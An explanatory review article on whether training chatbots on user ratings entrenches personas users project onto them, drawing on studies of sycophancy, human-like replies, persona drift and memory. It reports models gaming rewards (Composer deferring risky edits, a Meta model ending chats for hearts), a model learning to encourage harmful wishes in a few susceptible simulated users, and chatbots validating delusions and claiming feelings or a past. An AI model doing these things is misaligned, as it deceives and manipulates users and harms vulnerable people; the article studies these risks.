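# Does training on user feedback entrench the personas users project onto AI models?

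## What does it mean for user feedback to entrench a persona?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that learn from text how to continue a conversation. Companies often replace these models, and several use the reactions of ordinary users to shape the replacements. Many of those users talk to the chatbot as if it were a friend, a therapist or a fan. This could create a feedback loop in which people reward replies that fit the character they have in mind, the next model produces more such replies, and its users come to expect them. Researchers have asked a similar question about recommender systems, using the term "filter bubbles".

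Suppose a woman who lives alone has told a chatbot about her day every evening for a month. One night she writes that it is the only one who really listens, and asks whether it missed her. The chatbot replies that it did, and that it had been looking forward to hearing about her interview. She taps the thumbs-up. The company logs the conversation with a positive label, and when it next trains a model, it treats that label as evidence that the reply was good. The label doesn't record why she liked the reply. She may have liked being missed, the mention of her interview, or the quick answer.

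Her thumbs-up is a *deployment rating*, a judgement by an ordinary user of a deployed model. She gave it explicitly, but the company can also infer ratings from behaviour, such as returning the next day, continuing the conversation or choosing one of two replies.

### Personas, human-likeness and flattery

A *persona* is a stable pattern of voice, attitude and claimed traits in a model's replies. A *projected persona* is the character a user attributes to the model in conversation, such as a caring friend. A model that is dry and businesslike with most people may act like a caring friend when a user treats it as one. The worry is that training on user ratings will make the model's usual persona more like the projected one.

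Two kinds of behaviour matter most. The first is *anthropomorphic behaviour*, which means replies that present the model as human-like. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen such behaviours. Some are claims that the model is a person, has a body or has feelings. The rest, such as expressing empathy, concern its relationship with the user. In the paper's sample dialogue, a user asks how the model copes with uncomfortable situations, and the model answers that it takes deep breaths and steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming.

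*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or sound judgement support. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Human-likeness and sycophancy can easily occur separately. Suppose a user submits a flawed business plan. The reply "I've been rooting for you since you first told me about this, so I hate to say it, but the numbers don't work" is human-like and not sycophantic, while "Assessment: outstanding plan. No weaknesses identified" is sycophantic but impersonal. The two also overlap, which makes them awkward to measure separately. Ibrahim and colleagues count validation of the user as a human-like behaviour, and only validation and the use of first-person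 pronouns appeared in over half the messages of all four systems they tested. In the questionnaire behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), excitement is a facet of sycophancy, alongside uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, so a model that is only enthusiastic may score as somewhat sycophantic.

### How ratings reach the weights

Developers build a chat model in stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word-piece across a huge body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The trained network can continue a text in almost any voice, including a caring friend's, but does not consistently answer questions. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to do so by imitating good replies to example prompts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), humans or existing models write those replies.

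Then come preferences. In the classic version, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model*, which predicts how highly a reply will rate. It assigns a number r(x, y) to reply y in context x, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into the predicted probability that people prefer the first reply. This probability is 50% when the difference is zero and about 88% when it is two. In *reinforcement learning*, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The *optimisation pressure*, written λ, is how strongly this stage pushes the chat model towards high-reward replies and away from its starting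 point.

It matters a lot who rates the replies. Paid annotators typically follow written guidelines, compare replies side by side and have no stake in the conversation. Users follow no guidelines, usually see only one reply, and mostly don't rate it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. But users' ratings are free and plentiful, and training on them suits a company that wants people to enjoy its product, as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out.

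Rating single replies instead of comparing pairs seems to be a minor handicap for user feedback. Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining labelled replies. Its accuracy fell by only 3%. But the labels came from annotators who had seen both replies, so the experiment doesn't test whether users judge replies differently from annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, in three datasets, how much more often people preferred the more validating reply to the less validating one. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies to their own prompts. It was +3.4% among crowdworkers who imagined themselves as the user, and −2.3% among annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values.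 The datasets contain different prompts and replies, so this is not a clean comparison of users with annotators, but it is a reason to be wary of treating them as interchangeable.

The most direct way to train a model on user ratings is to use them as a reward. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its reward signals in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because of sycophancy. Meta's experiment with Love reactions, or hearts, is better documented. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million labelled replies to predict whether a reply would receive a Love reaction. Across ten earlier candidate models, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions measured in live tests. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions.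 The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The 28% is a relative gain on a rare event, from roughly 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Still, one round of training on user reactions made replies noticeably more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and no real change in length. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where one would expect users to project personas most. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or claims of friendship, so the result shows only that the model became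 "bubblier."

Training on user feedback can also strengthen habits that no user wanted or projected onto the model, because it reinforces whatever tends to accompany a positive rating. Users often leave a heart when they sign off, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to have one. The model trained hardest on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes turn after turn, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

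Businesses care more about *retention*, the share of users who come back, but retention is slow to observe and hard to attribute to any single reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case from the companion app Chai, which used retention to evaluate the system but not to train the reward model. The reward model learned instead from whether users kept chatting, whether they asked for a new reply, and their star ratings. It then chose the best of four candidate replies, without changing the chatbot's weights. After thirty days, retention was 30% higher with a reward model based on whether users kept chatting and did not ask for a new reply than with no reward model. As future work, Irvine and colleagues proposed alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, which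 would close the feedback loop.

Meta has since run something close to that. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Meta also built predictors of user behaviour but found them unfit for direct reinforcement learning, partly because users give thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are most common. It therefore used two of them, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate replies for the next fine-tuning set. User ratings still influenced training this way, but less than they would have through direct reinforcement learning.

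Ratings can also influence which model is released without entering the training data. Before a release, companies run A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one. Nie and colleagues compared engagement over seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A company that chose among candidate models this way would be selecting for users' reactions even if it never trained on ratings, and over fifteen versions the effects could add up.

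The quickest feedback loop on record is in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates the weights and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Composer, too, learned to exploit gaps in the reward, at one point putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it incurred no penalty for code it hadn't written. The Cursor team argues that live users are a good defence against such tricks, because people trying to get things done are unforgiving. That is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but much less reassuring for the woman with the interview, who got exactly what she asked for. Pressure to train this way is still growing. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that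 systems in general give up performance indefinitely if they make little use of the feedback they receive after deployment.

### What the loop would need

"Entrench" can mean three things here. If 10% of a model's replies claim friendship with the user, and the figure rises to 15% in the next version and 20% in the one after, that is *amplification*. If it stays at 10%, that is *persistence*, which may have nothing to do with ratings, since the developer may like the trait or an older model with the trait may have generated the fine-tuning examples. *Lock-in* means that the level at which a trait settles depends on where it started, and that it stays there unless somebody intervenes. For example, two companies might use the same method, but one starts at 10% and settles at 5%, while the other starts at 30% and settles at 60%. The history of a single product cannot establish lock-in because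 it doesn't show what would have happened from a different starting point. This is one reason to use theory, in particular *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data they will next learn from.

For ratings to entrench a projected persona in the full sense, four things have to hold:

1. Users project a persona onto the model, and it shows in how they address it.
2. Their ratings favour replies that fit the projection.
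3. Training on those ratings shifts the model towards such replies.
4. The shifted model changes who uses it, what they project or how they rate.

Projection would have little effect on training if the people who project seldom rated responses, or if ratings from people who treat the model as a tool far outnumbered theirs. But Han and colleagues found that heart reactions at Meta were concentrated in bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so people seeking a friend may well be over-represented in that feedback.

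The assumption that users like companion-like behaviour is less certain. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) simulated 2,240 conversations, most of which included a companion-like behaviour such as validation or a claim to emotions, and showed them to 628 people in the United States and then to 3,646 across four countries. Companion-like behaviour made the chatbot less likable and less trusted. If users rated their own conversations that way, training on their feedback would make models less companion-like. But these raters were reading conversations they had not taken part in, and a user can welcome a declaration of friendship that an onlooker finds mawkish. Training on feedback can also reinforce a behaviour even if the average user disapproves of it. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded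 encouragement of harmful wishes such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with the rest. Because another language model played the users, the experiment is evidence of what training can do with such users, but not of how many there are.

Training on user feedback might also do little to strengthen a trait that users prefer, either because other rewards outweigh that preference or because the model already had the trait. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons,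 by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is strong evidence against blaming preferences by default, but it comes from the preference datasets of open models, not from ratings that a company gathers from its own users. Results might vary because, according to a theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. Whether they are over-represented depends on the raters and the model.

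The last link fails if users' tastes and habits don't depend on which model they talk to. There is little evidence on whether they do. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model fitted to preferences up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of static comparisons from that batch but only 57.2% of October's. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance. Something changed between versions, but the labels came from annotators, and the product and its replies were changing too, so the drop doesn't prove that users had changed. Amplification can happen even if users don't change. If each new model starts from the last, users with a steady liking for warmth could make the models warmer every round. Lock-in through users, however, can happen only if the model changes them or changes which of them stay.

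## How does a user's projected persona take hold in a conversation?

A chatbot can take on a character within a few messages, long before anyone trains a model on the conversation. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the conversation so far, along with any standing instructions from the company or the user. The model generates a reply that fits this text, called its *context*, while its weights stay the same.

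Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot why the leaves on his lemon tree are turning yellow. It lists some likely causes, and he writes back, "Thanks, Rosa. You must have kept a garden once." The context now contains someone called Rosa, and in most writing a person thanked warmly by name answers warmly. The model might still reply that it is a program and has never had a garden, which would probably end the character there. But suppose it replies that it has always had a soft spot for lemon trees, and he asks what else she grew. A denial would now contradict the previous reply, while naming another plant would fit everything so far, so the model says it grew figs. He tells Rosa that she is easier to talk to than his son. The teacher invented the name and the garden, but each reply has made them more believable to him.

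In tests, human-like behaviour tends to build up over a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model play the user in five-turn conversations with four chatbots from 2024. For nine of the fourteen human-like behaviours they measured, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. Chatbots were also more likely to give a human-like reply if their previous reply had been human-like, especially for the rarer behaviours, such as claiming feelings or a body. Some of this may only reflect the topic, since a chat about childhood invites such claims at every turn.

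The replies also affect how people see the chatbot. In the same study, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had instructed to be either very human-like or barely so. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the very human-like version scored 4 and the other 3.25. People who had talked to the very human-like version were also more likely to describe it as they would a person.

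Evidence from real conversations is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed more than 391,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a user treated it as a person, claims of sentience were 2.3 times more likely. But a chat that is already romantic will contain declarations from both sides, whoever started it, and the study included only people who reported harm. The logs show that projection and confirmation occur together in severe cases, but not how often chatbots respond this way to ordinary users.

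### How people direct a character

On Character.AI, a service where people write characters and chat with them, playing a part is the whole point. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied 22,374 posts from the service's forum on Reddit, written between October 2022 and March 2025. They coded samples by hand and had GPT-4o-mini label the full set. Four of their themes concern how a character takes shape:

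| What the posts discuss | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the character stays consistent with the story and its own identity | 5,166 | 23.1% |
| How its creator and other users have shaped it | 2,347 | 10.5% |
| Keeping it in line with the user's idea of it | 1,619 | 7.2% |
| "Training" it to play a part | 1,441 | 6.4% |

Users do the "training" mostly by writing. One user described writing a full paragraph on each character's personality and abilities, close to the 500-character limit. Another found that sample dialogue worked best. People also edited replies towards what they wanted, expecting the next one to be similar, or asked for new replies until one fitted. One user had to summarise the plot every four messages to restate that the character was not supposed to be nice.

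Nearly all of this changes the context, not the model's weights. Editing a reply works because the model receives the edited version as part of the conversation and continues from there. Ratings are the main exception, because a company that stores them can train on them later. One user recommended rating the character's replies to keep it in line.

Even with this much effort, users don't always get the character they want. One user, who was 5'5", specified that a character was 5'3" and shorter than them, but the character kept "towering over" them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to storytelling habits in the model's training data, where romantic leads tend to be tall. Some users also have their own theory of the slower loop through training. One blamed the characters' domineering manner on other people's fantasies, which they believed had trained the AI to act that way. The study doesn't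 test that theory, and it relies on what enthusiasts on one forum chose to post, but it does show that people notice characters drifting towards some shared default and try to prevent it.

A chatbot's personality still seems to affect people who know it is artificial. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy and subservience. The software turned the settings into written instructions and sent them to GPT-4.1 with every message. Participants reported seeing the chatbot as more human-like and trusting it more, even though they had set its personality themselves.

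### Can a chatbot and a user reinforce each other's beliefs?

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that when a user supplies a character and the model plays it, the process can also strengthen what the user believes, including the belief that the chatbot is a friend. The title comes from a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.

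In their account, a user starts with a belief, perhaps that colleagues are shutting him out. The chatbot tends to agree with users and adapt to what they reveal about themselves, so it treats the belief as reasonable. People give extra weight to information that supports what they already think, and here the support comes from a source that seems knowledgeable and kind. The user returns more convinced and says so, which adds a stronger version of the belief to the context for the next reply. A friend might eventually object or tire of the subject, but a chatbot is more likely to back down when challenged, and a user who dislikes its attitude can give it new instructions or start again.

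Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying degrees of paranoia who hadn't been invited to a team lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The user's score predicted the chatbot's next score (coefficient 0.45), and the chatbot's score predicted the user's (0.37). This is decent evidence that GPT-4o-mini picks up a user's paranoia, but weak evidence about people, because no person took part and the researchers had told the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which were written to encourage paranoia.

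They also caution that little direct evidence shows that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people more open to changing their beliefs. Heavy users of ChatGPT are more likely to call it a friend and tend to be worse off, but this may be because lonely people use it more. In one experiment they cite, which used general-knowledge questions, people's views of the chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their beliefs better than their views of its consciousness. If that holds more widely, Rosa's sound advice about overwatering may do more to win the teacher's trust than her imaginary fig does. Sycophancy could then change people's beliefs even if they don't see the chatbot as a friend, and a friendly persona could take hold without changing their beliefs about other things.

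### Why can a model take up a persona at all?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out an explanation that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have found useful. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of texts such as a story in which David wants the same job as his friend Linda. To do this, it has to represent what each of them wants and knows, so it becomes able to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly talk to that one. But a suitable context can still bring out the others.

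This would explain some otherwise odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Probably nobody trained it to say that, but a human shopkeeper might well say something similar.

The persona selection model also predicts that training on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply in that situation, and that this change will affect its behaviour in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code have later produced text expressing a wish to harm people. By the same logic, training on a thumbs-up for Rosa's fig could teach the model a false claim about a garden and also favour a character with a personal past, who might claim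 a childhood and hurt feelings too. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, so it gives a reason to look for such side effects but doesn't prove that they occur.

### How far do models drift from the default persona?

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), offers a way to measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had three open models answer the same 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also recorded the models answering normally. The *Assistant axis* is the difference between the two averages:

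v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation across the roles).

The further a reply's activations lie along v, the more Assistant-like the model's state. To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues changed the activations directly. When they told the model Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In models that have only been through pretraining, pushing activations towards the Assistant end brings out helpful human types such as therapists and consultants, which supports the idea that later training builds the Assistant out of characters the model already had.

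Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with one of three leading models playing the user. The models being tested drifted slightly when helping with coding and writing but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. They moved well away from that range in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models did this, whichever model played the user. Emotional disclosure and demands that the model describe its inner experience led to some of the largest departures, while practical questions kept it close to the default.

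The measurements suggest that drifting into a persona does not make a model keep drifting. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker dealing in inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

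This seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that one human-like reply makes another more likely, but the user's messages can explain both results. A warm reply encourages the user to write warmly, which keeps the model in character. On this reading, Rosa lasts because the teacher keeps talking to her. If he asked for a watering schedule in a table, the model might answer as the Assistant again, then return to being Rosa when he thanked her.

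When the user keeps going, the persona can become quite extreme. In one simulated conversation, a user grew attached to Llama 3.3. The model at first said its purpose was to provide assistance, but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Qwen promised an isolated user it would be with them forever.

These results are limited because other language models played most of the users, and the tested models were well behind the frontier, with at most 70 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. The axis also measures only how far a model has moved from the Assistant, not which character it has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and a flatterer could presumably stay close to it because it would still act like an assistant, though an eager one.

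### What do memory and custom instructions add?

Without memory, the teacher would have to introduce Rosa again in every new chat. Some users do this by hand. Moore and colleagues describe a person who asked the chatbot to write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it as they went. Others devised coded messages to check that the chatbot was still "theirs".

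Chatbots increasingly restore a persona in new conversations automatically. *Custom instructions* are text that a user writes once and the software adds to every conversation. *Memory* systems store notes about the user or search old chats for relevant passages, then add these to the context. A note that the user calls the assistant Rosa and enjoys talking about her garden would bring the character back on the first turn.

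Memory can also make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without that history. Of the kinds of context they tested, profiles summarising the user were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context that didn't come from a user, so knowing the person can't be the whole explanation. Models mirrored a user's opinions more only when they could infer those opinions from the context. Jain and colleagues measured sycophancy, not whether a particular character persisted, but the mechanism that carries a user's opinions into a new conversation can also carry Rosa.

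Because these notes are stored outside the model, they can also remain after it is replaced. If the company changes the model but keeps the notes, Rosa may seem much the same to the teacher, even though nobody trained a model on his ratings. A user's report that a companion survived an update is therefore poor evidence that its persona is in the new model's weights.

If the teacher deletes his chats and saved notes, the Rosa persona disappears. When his neighbour asks the same model why his lemon tree has yellow leaves, he gets a plain list of reasons. But training changes the model's weights, which all its users share. If the company trains on the teacher's thumbs-up and thousands like it, the next model might only play along more readily with people who treat it as a friend. Or it might become a little more like Rosa with everyone, including the neighbour.

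## Do users rate human-like and agreeable replies more highly?

Training can spread Rosa's manner to other users only if people rate it more highly, and the teacher's thumbs-up could reward her either for sycophancy or for talking like a human. Suppose he complains that his son never calls, and Rosa replies that the son is plainly selfish and that her own children were just the same. Calling the son selfish is sycophantic, since the model has heard only one side of the story, and claiming to have children is human-like. People fairly reliably give higher ratings to replies that take their side, but whether they prefer human-like replies depends on who they are and why they are using the model.

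### Agreement and praise

The early evidence came from annotators. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset that records which reply a person preferred. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a model to predict the person's choice:

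P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ ).

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have it equally. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters, and σ converts a reward difference into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply annotators preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

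Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when the two preferences conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The replies were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but less often for the harder misconceptions.

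The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, favoured the agreeing reply more strongly, scoring it above the bare correction 95% of the time. It scored the agreeing reply above the explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and less often on the rest. Much of the apparent preference for sycophancy in the 95% figure may therefore be a preference for a fuller answer. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the test is only weak evidence of how people rate a reply that tells them *they* are wrong.

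Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, directly tested whether users rate agreeable replies more highly. They first gave 11 leading models thousands of prompts about personal matters. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had ruled against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

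Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

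The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on each rating, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
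| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All twelve effects are statistically significant and reasonably large for such a small intervention. In the live chat, a single conversation left people about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They still rated the chatbot more highly, and their stated likelihood of returning rose by 13%.

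Participants don't seem to have knowingly rewarded flattery. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it merely echoed their own views. If the teacher believes his son is selfish, a reply that agrees will seem perceptive to him. Asking users to rate replies for honesty would therefore probably not remove the bias.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no middle condition. The chatbot either validated the user's actions or disapproved of them, and Cheng and colleagues report that people often took attempts at a neutral reply as approval. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. A reward model fitted to such ratings would steer training away from criticism either way, but the distinction affects how far the process could go. A model that already sides with most users can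 become more sycophantic mainly by gushing, and these experiments don't test whether people prefer gushing to mild agreement. They also recorded only whether people said they would return to the chatbot, not whether they did.

### How do people rate such replies in practice?

The experimenters asked every participant for a rating, whereas people using a chatbot give one only when they choose to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at these voluntary ratings in a study of Claude.ai conversations that could "disempower" users. Such conversations might leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements that should be their own, or personal decisions. A language model graded each conversation for all three, from none to severe. For false beliefs, "moderate" includes validating a questionable belief, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion.

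In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations of all three kinds graded moderate or severe received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. This is directly relevant to sycophancy, because sycophantic validation was the most common way in which the chatbot risked distorting someone's beliefs. In some of the worst cases, it told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

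In the same study, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them. These users said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. That is probably an undercount, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The regrets come from the December sample and the ratings from the store of user feedback, so the study doesn't show that the same people approved of a reply and then regretted it. But ratings could fail to reflect such regret, because people tap thumbs-up during the conversation, before they have sent the message and seen what happens.

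The higher approval rate has other possible explanations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. If people discussing their marriage give thumbs-up more readily than people fixing code, conversations with this potential could have a higher approval rate than the overall baseline even if nobody preferred validation. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may like to defer. Still, the result points in the same direction as the experiments, in which random assignment ruled out such differences between users, and the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed.

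### Human-like replies

In one of the quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied sycophancy and a warm, human-like style independently in the same replies. Sycophancy raised every rating, but the human-like style had no significant effect of its own on rated quality, trust or the wish to return. The only sign that style mattered was that sycophancy raised trust in the adviser's integrity by less when the reply sounded human. When the researchers told participants that a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and were more willing to return, although the text was the same.

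Larger datasets suggest that people may even slightly prefer replies that sound less human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured tone by asking how naturally a text follows "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said". For a text s, the score is

T(s) = log [ P("he said" or "she said", then s) / P("it said", then s) ],

where the probabilities come from GPT-2, an early language model. "Hello!" gets a positive score and a block of code a negative one. Across five preference datasets, the preferred replies had lower scores on average than the rejected replies to the same prompts. The gap was widest in PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, but even there the preferred replies were only 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception, with a 3% difference the other way that was not statistically significant.

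This finding has two limitations. Some of the five datasets are poor evidence about chatbot users; in UltraFeedback, for example, an AI made the judgements. More importantly, the replies in a pair often came from different models, and the chattier one was often just a worse answer. In one pair, a user asked how to make some code asynchronous. The losing reply began by promising to help, while the winner started listing ways to do it. In another, a weak model gave its age as 30 and lost to one that said it was an AI.

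Cheng and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to sound less human and had annotators compare its replies with the original's on 500 prompts. Annotators preferred the less human version 40% of the time and the original 36%, not a clear difference. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "personable", while others disliked it for implying feelings it couldn't have. The safest reading is that people asking ordinary questions don't care much about tone but resent pleasantries that replace an answer.

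Chatbot Arena's votes make up another of the five datasets. Its voters preferred the less human-like reply on every topic that Cheng and colleagues examined, including life advice, but they also favoured validation in the cases that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. Voters like these can apparently want validation from a chatbot without wanting it to sound human.

When asked directly, though, people say they want more human-like chatbots. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 76.2% said they would prefer an AI that was more human-like or much more human-like. When participants explained what felt human, about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, a quarter mentioned being understood and over a fifth mentioned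 the speed of the replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul. A request for a "more human" chatbot may therefore be mostly a request for one that follows what people say, and not necessarily for details like Rosa's fig tree.

In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made the chatbot more human-like for some of 2,400 people in six countries. One set of changes gave it a human name and icon, a casual tone and a less regular rhythm. Another made it warmer and more empathetic, and had it ask social follow-up questions. When the chatbot had both sets of changes, people rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale and exchanged about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages with it. Trust didn't change, as measured by a game where participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. They gave the most and least human-like versions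 almost exactly the same amount.

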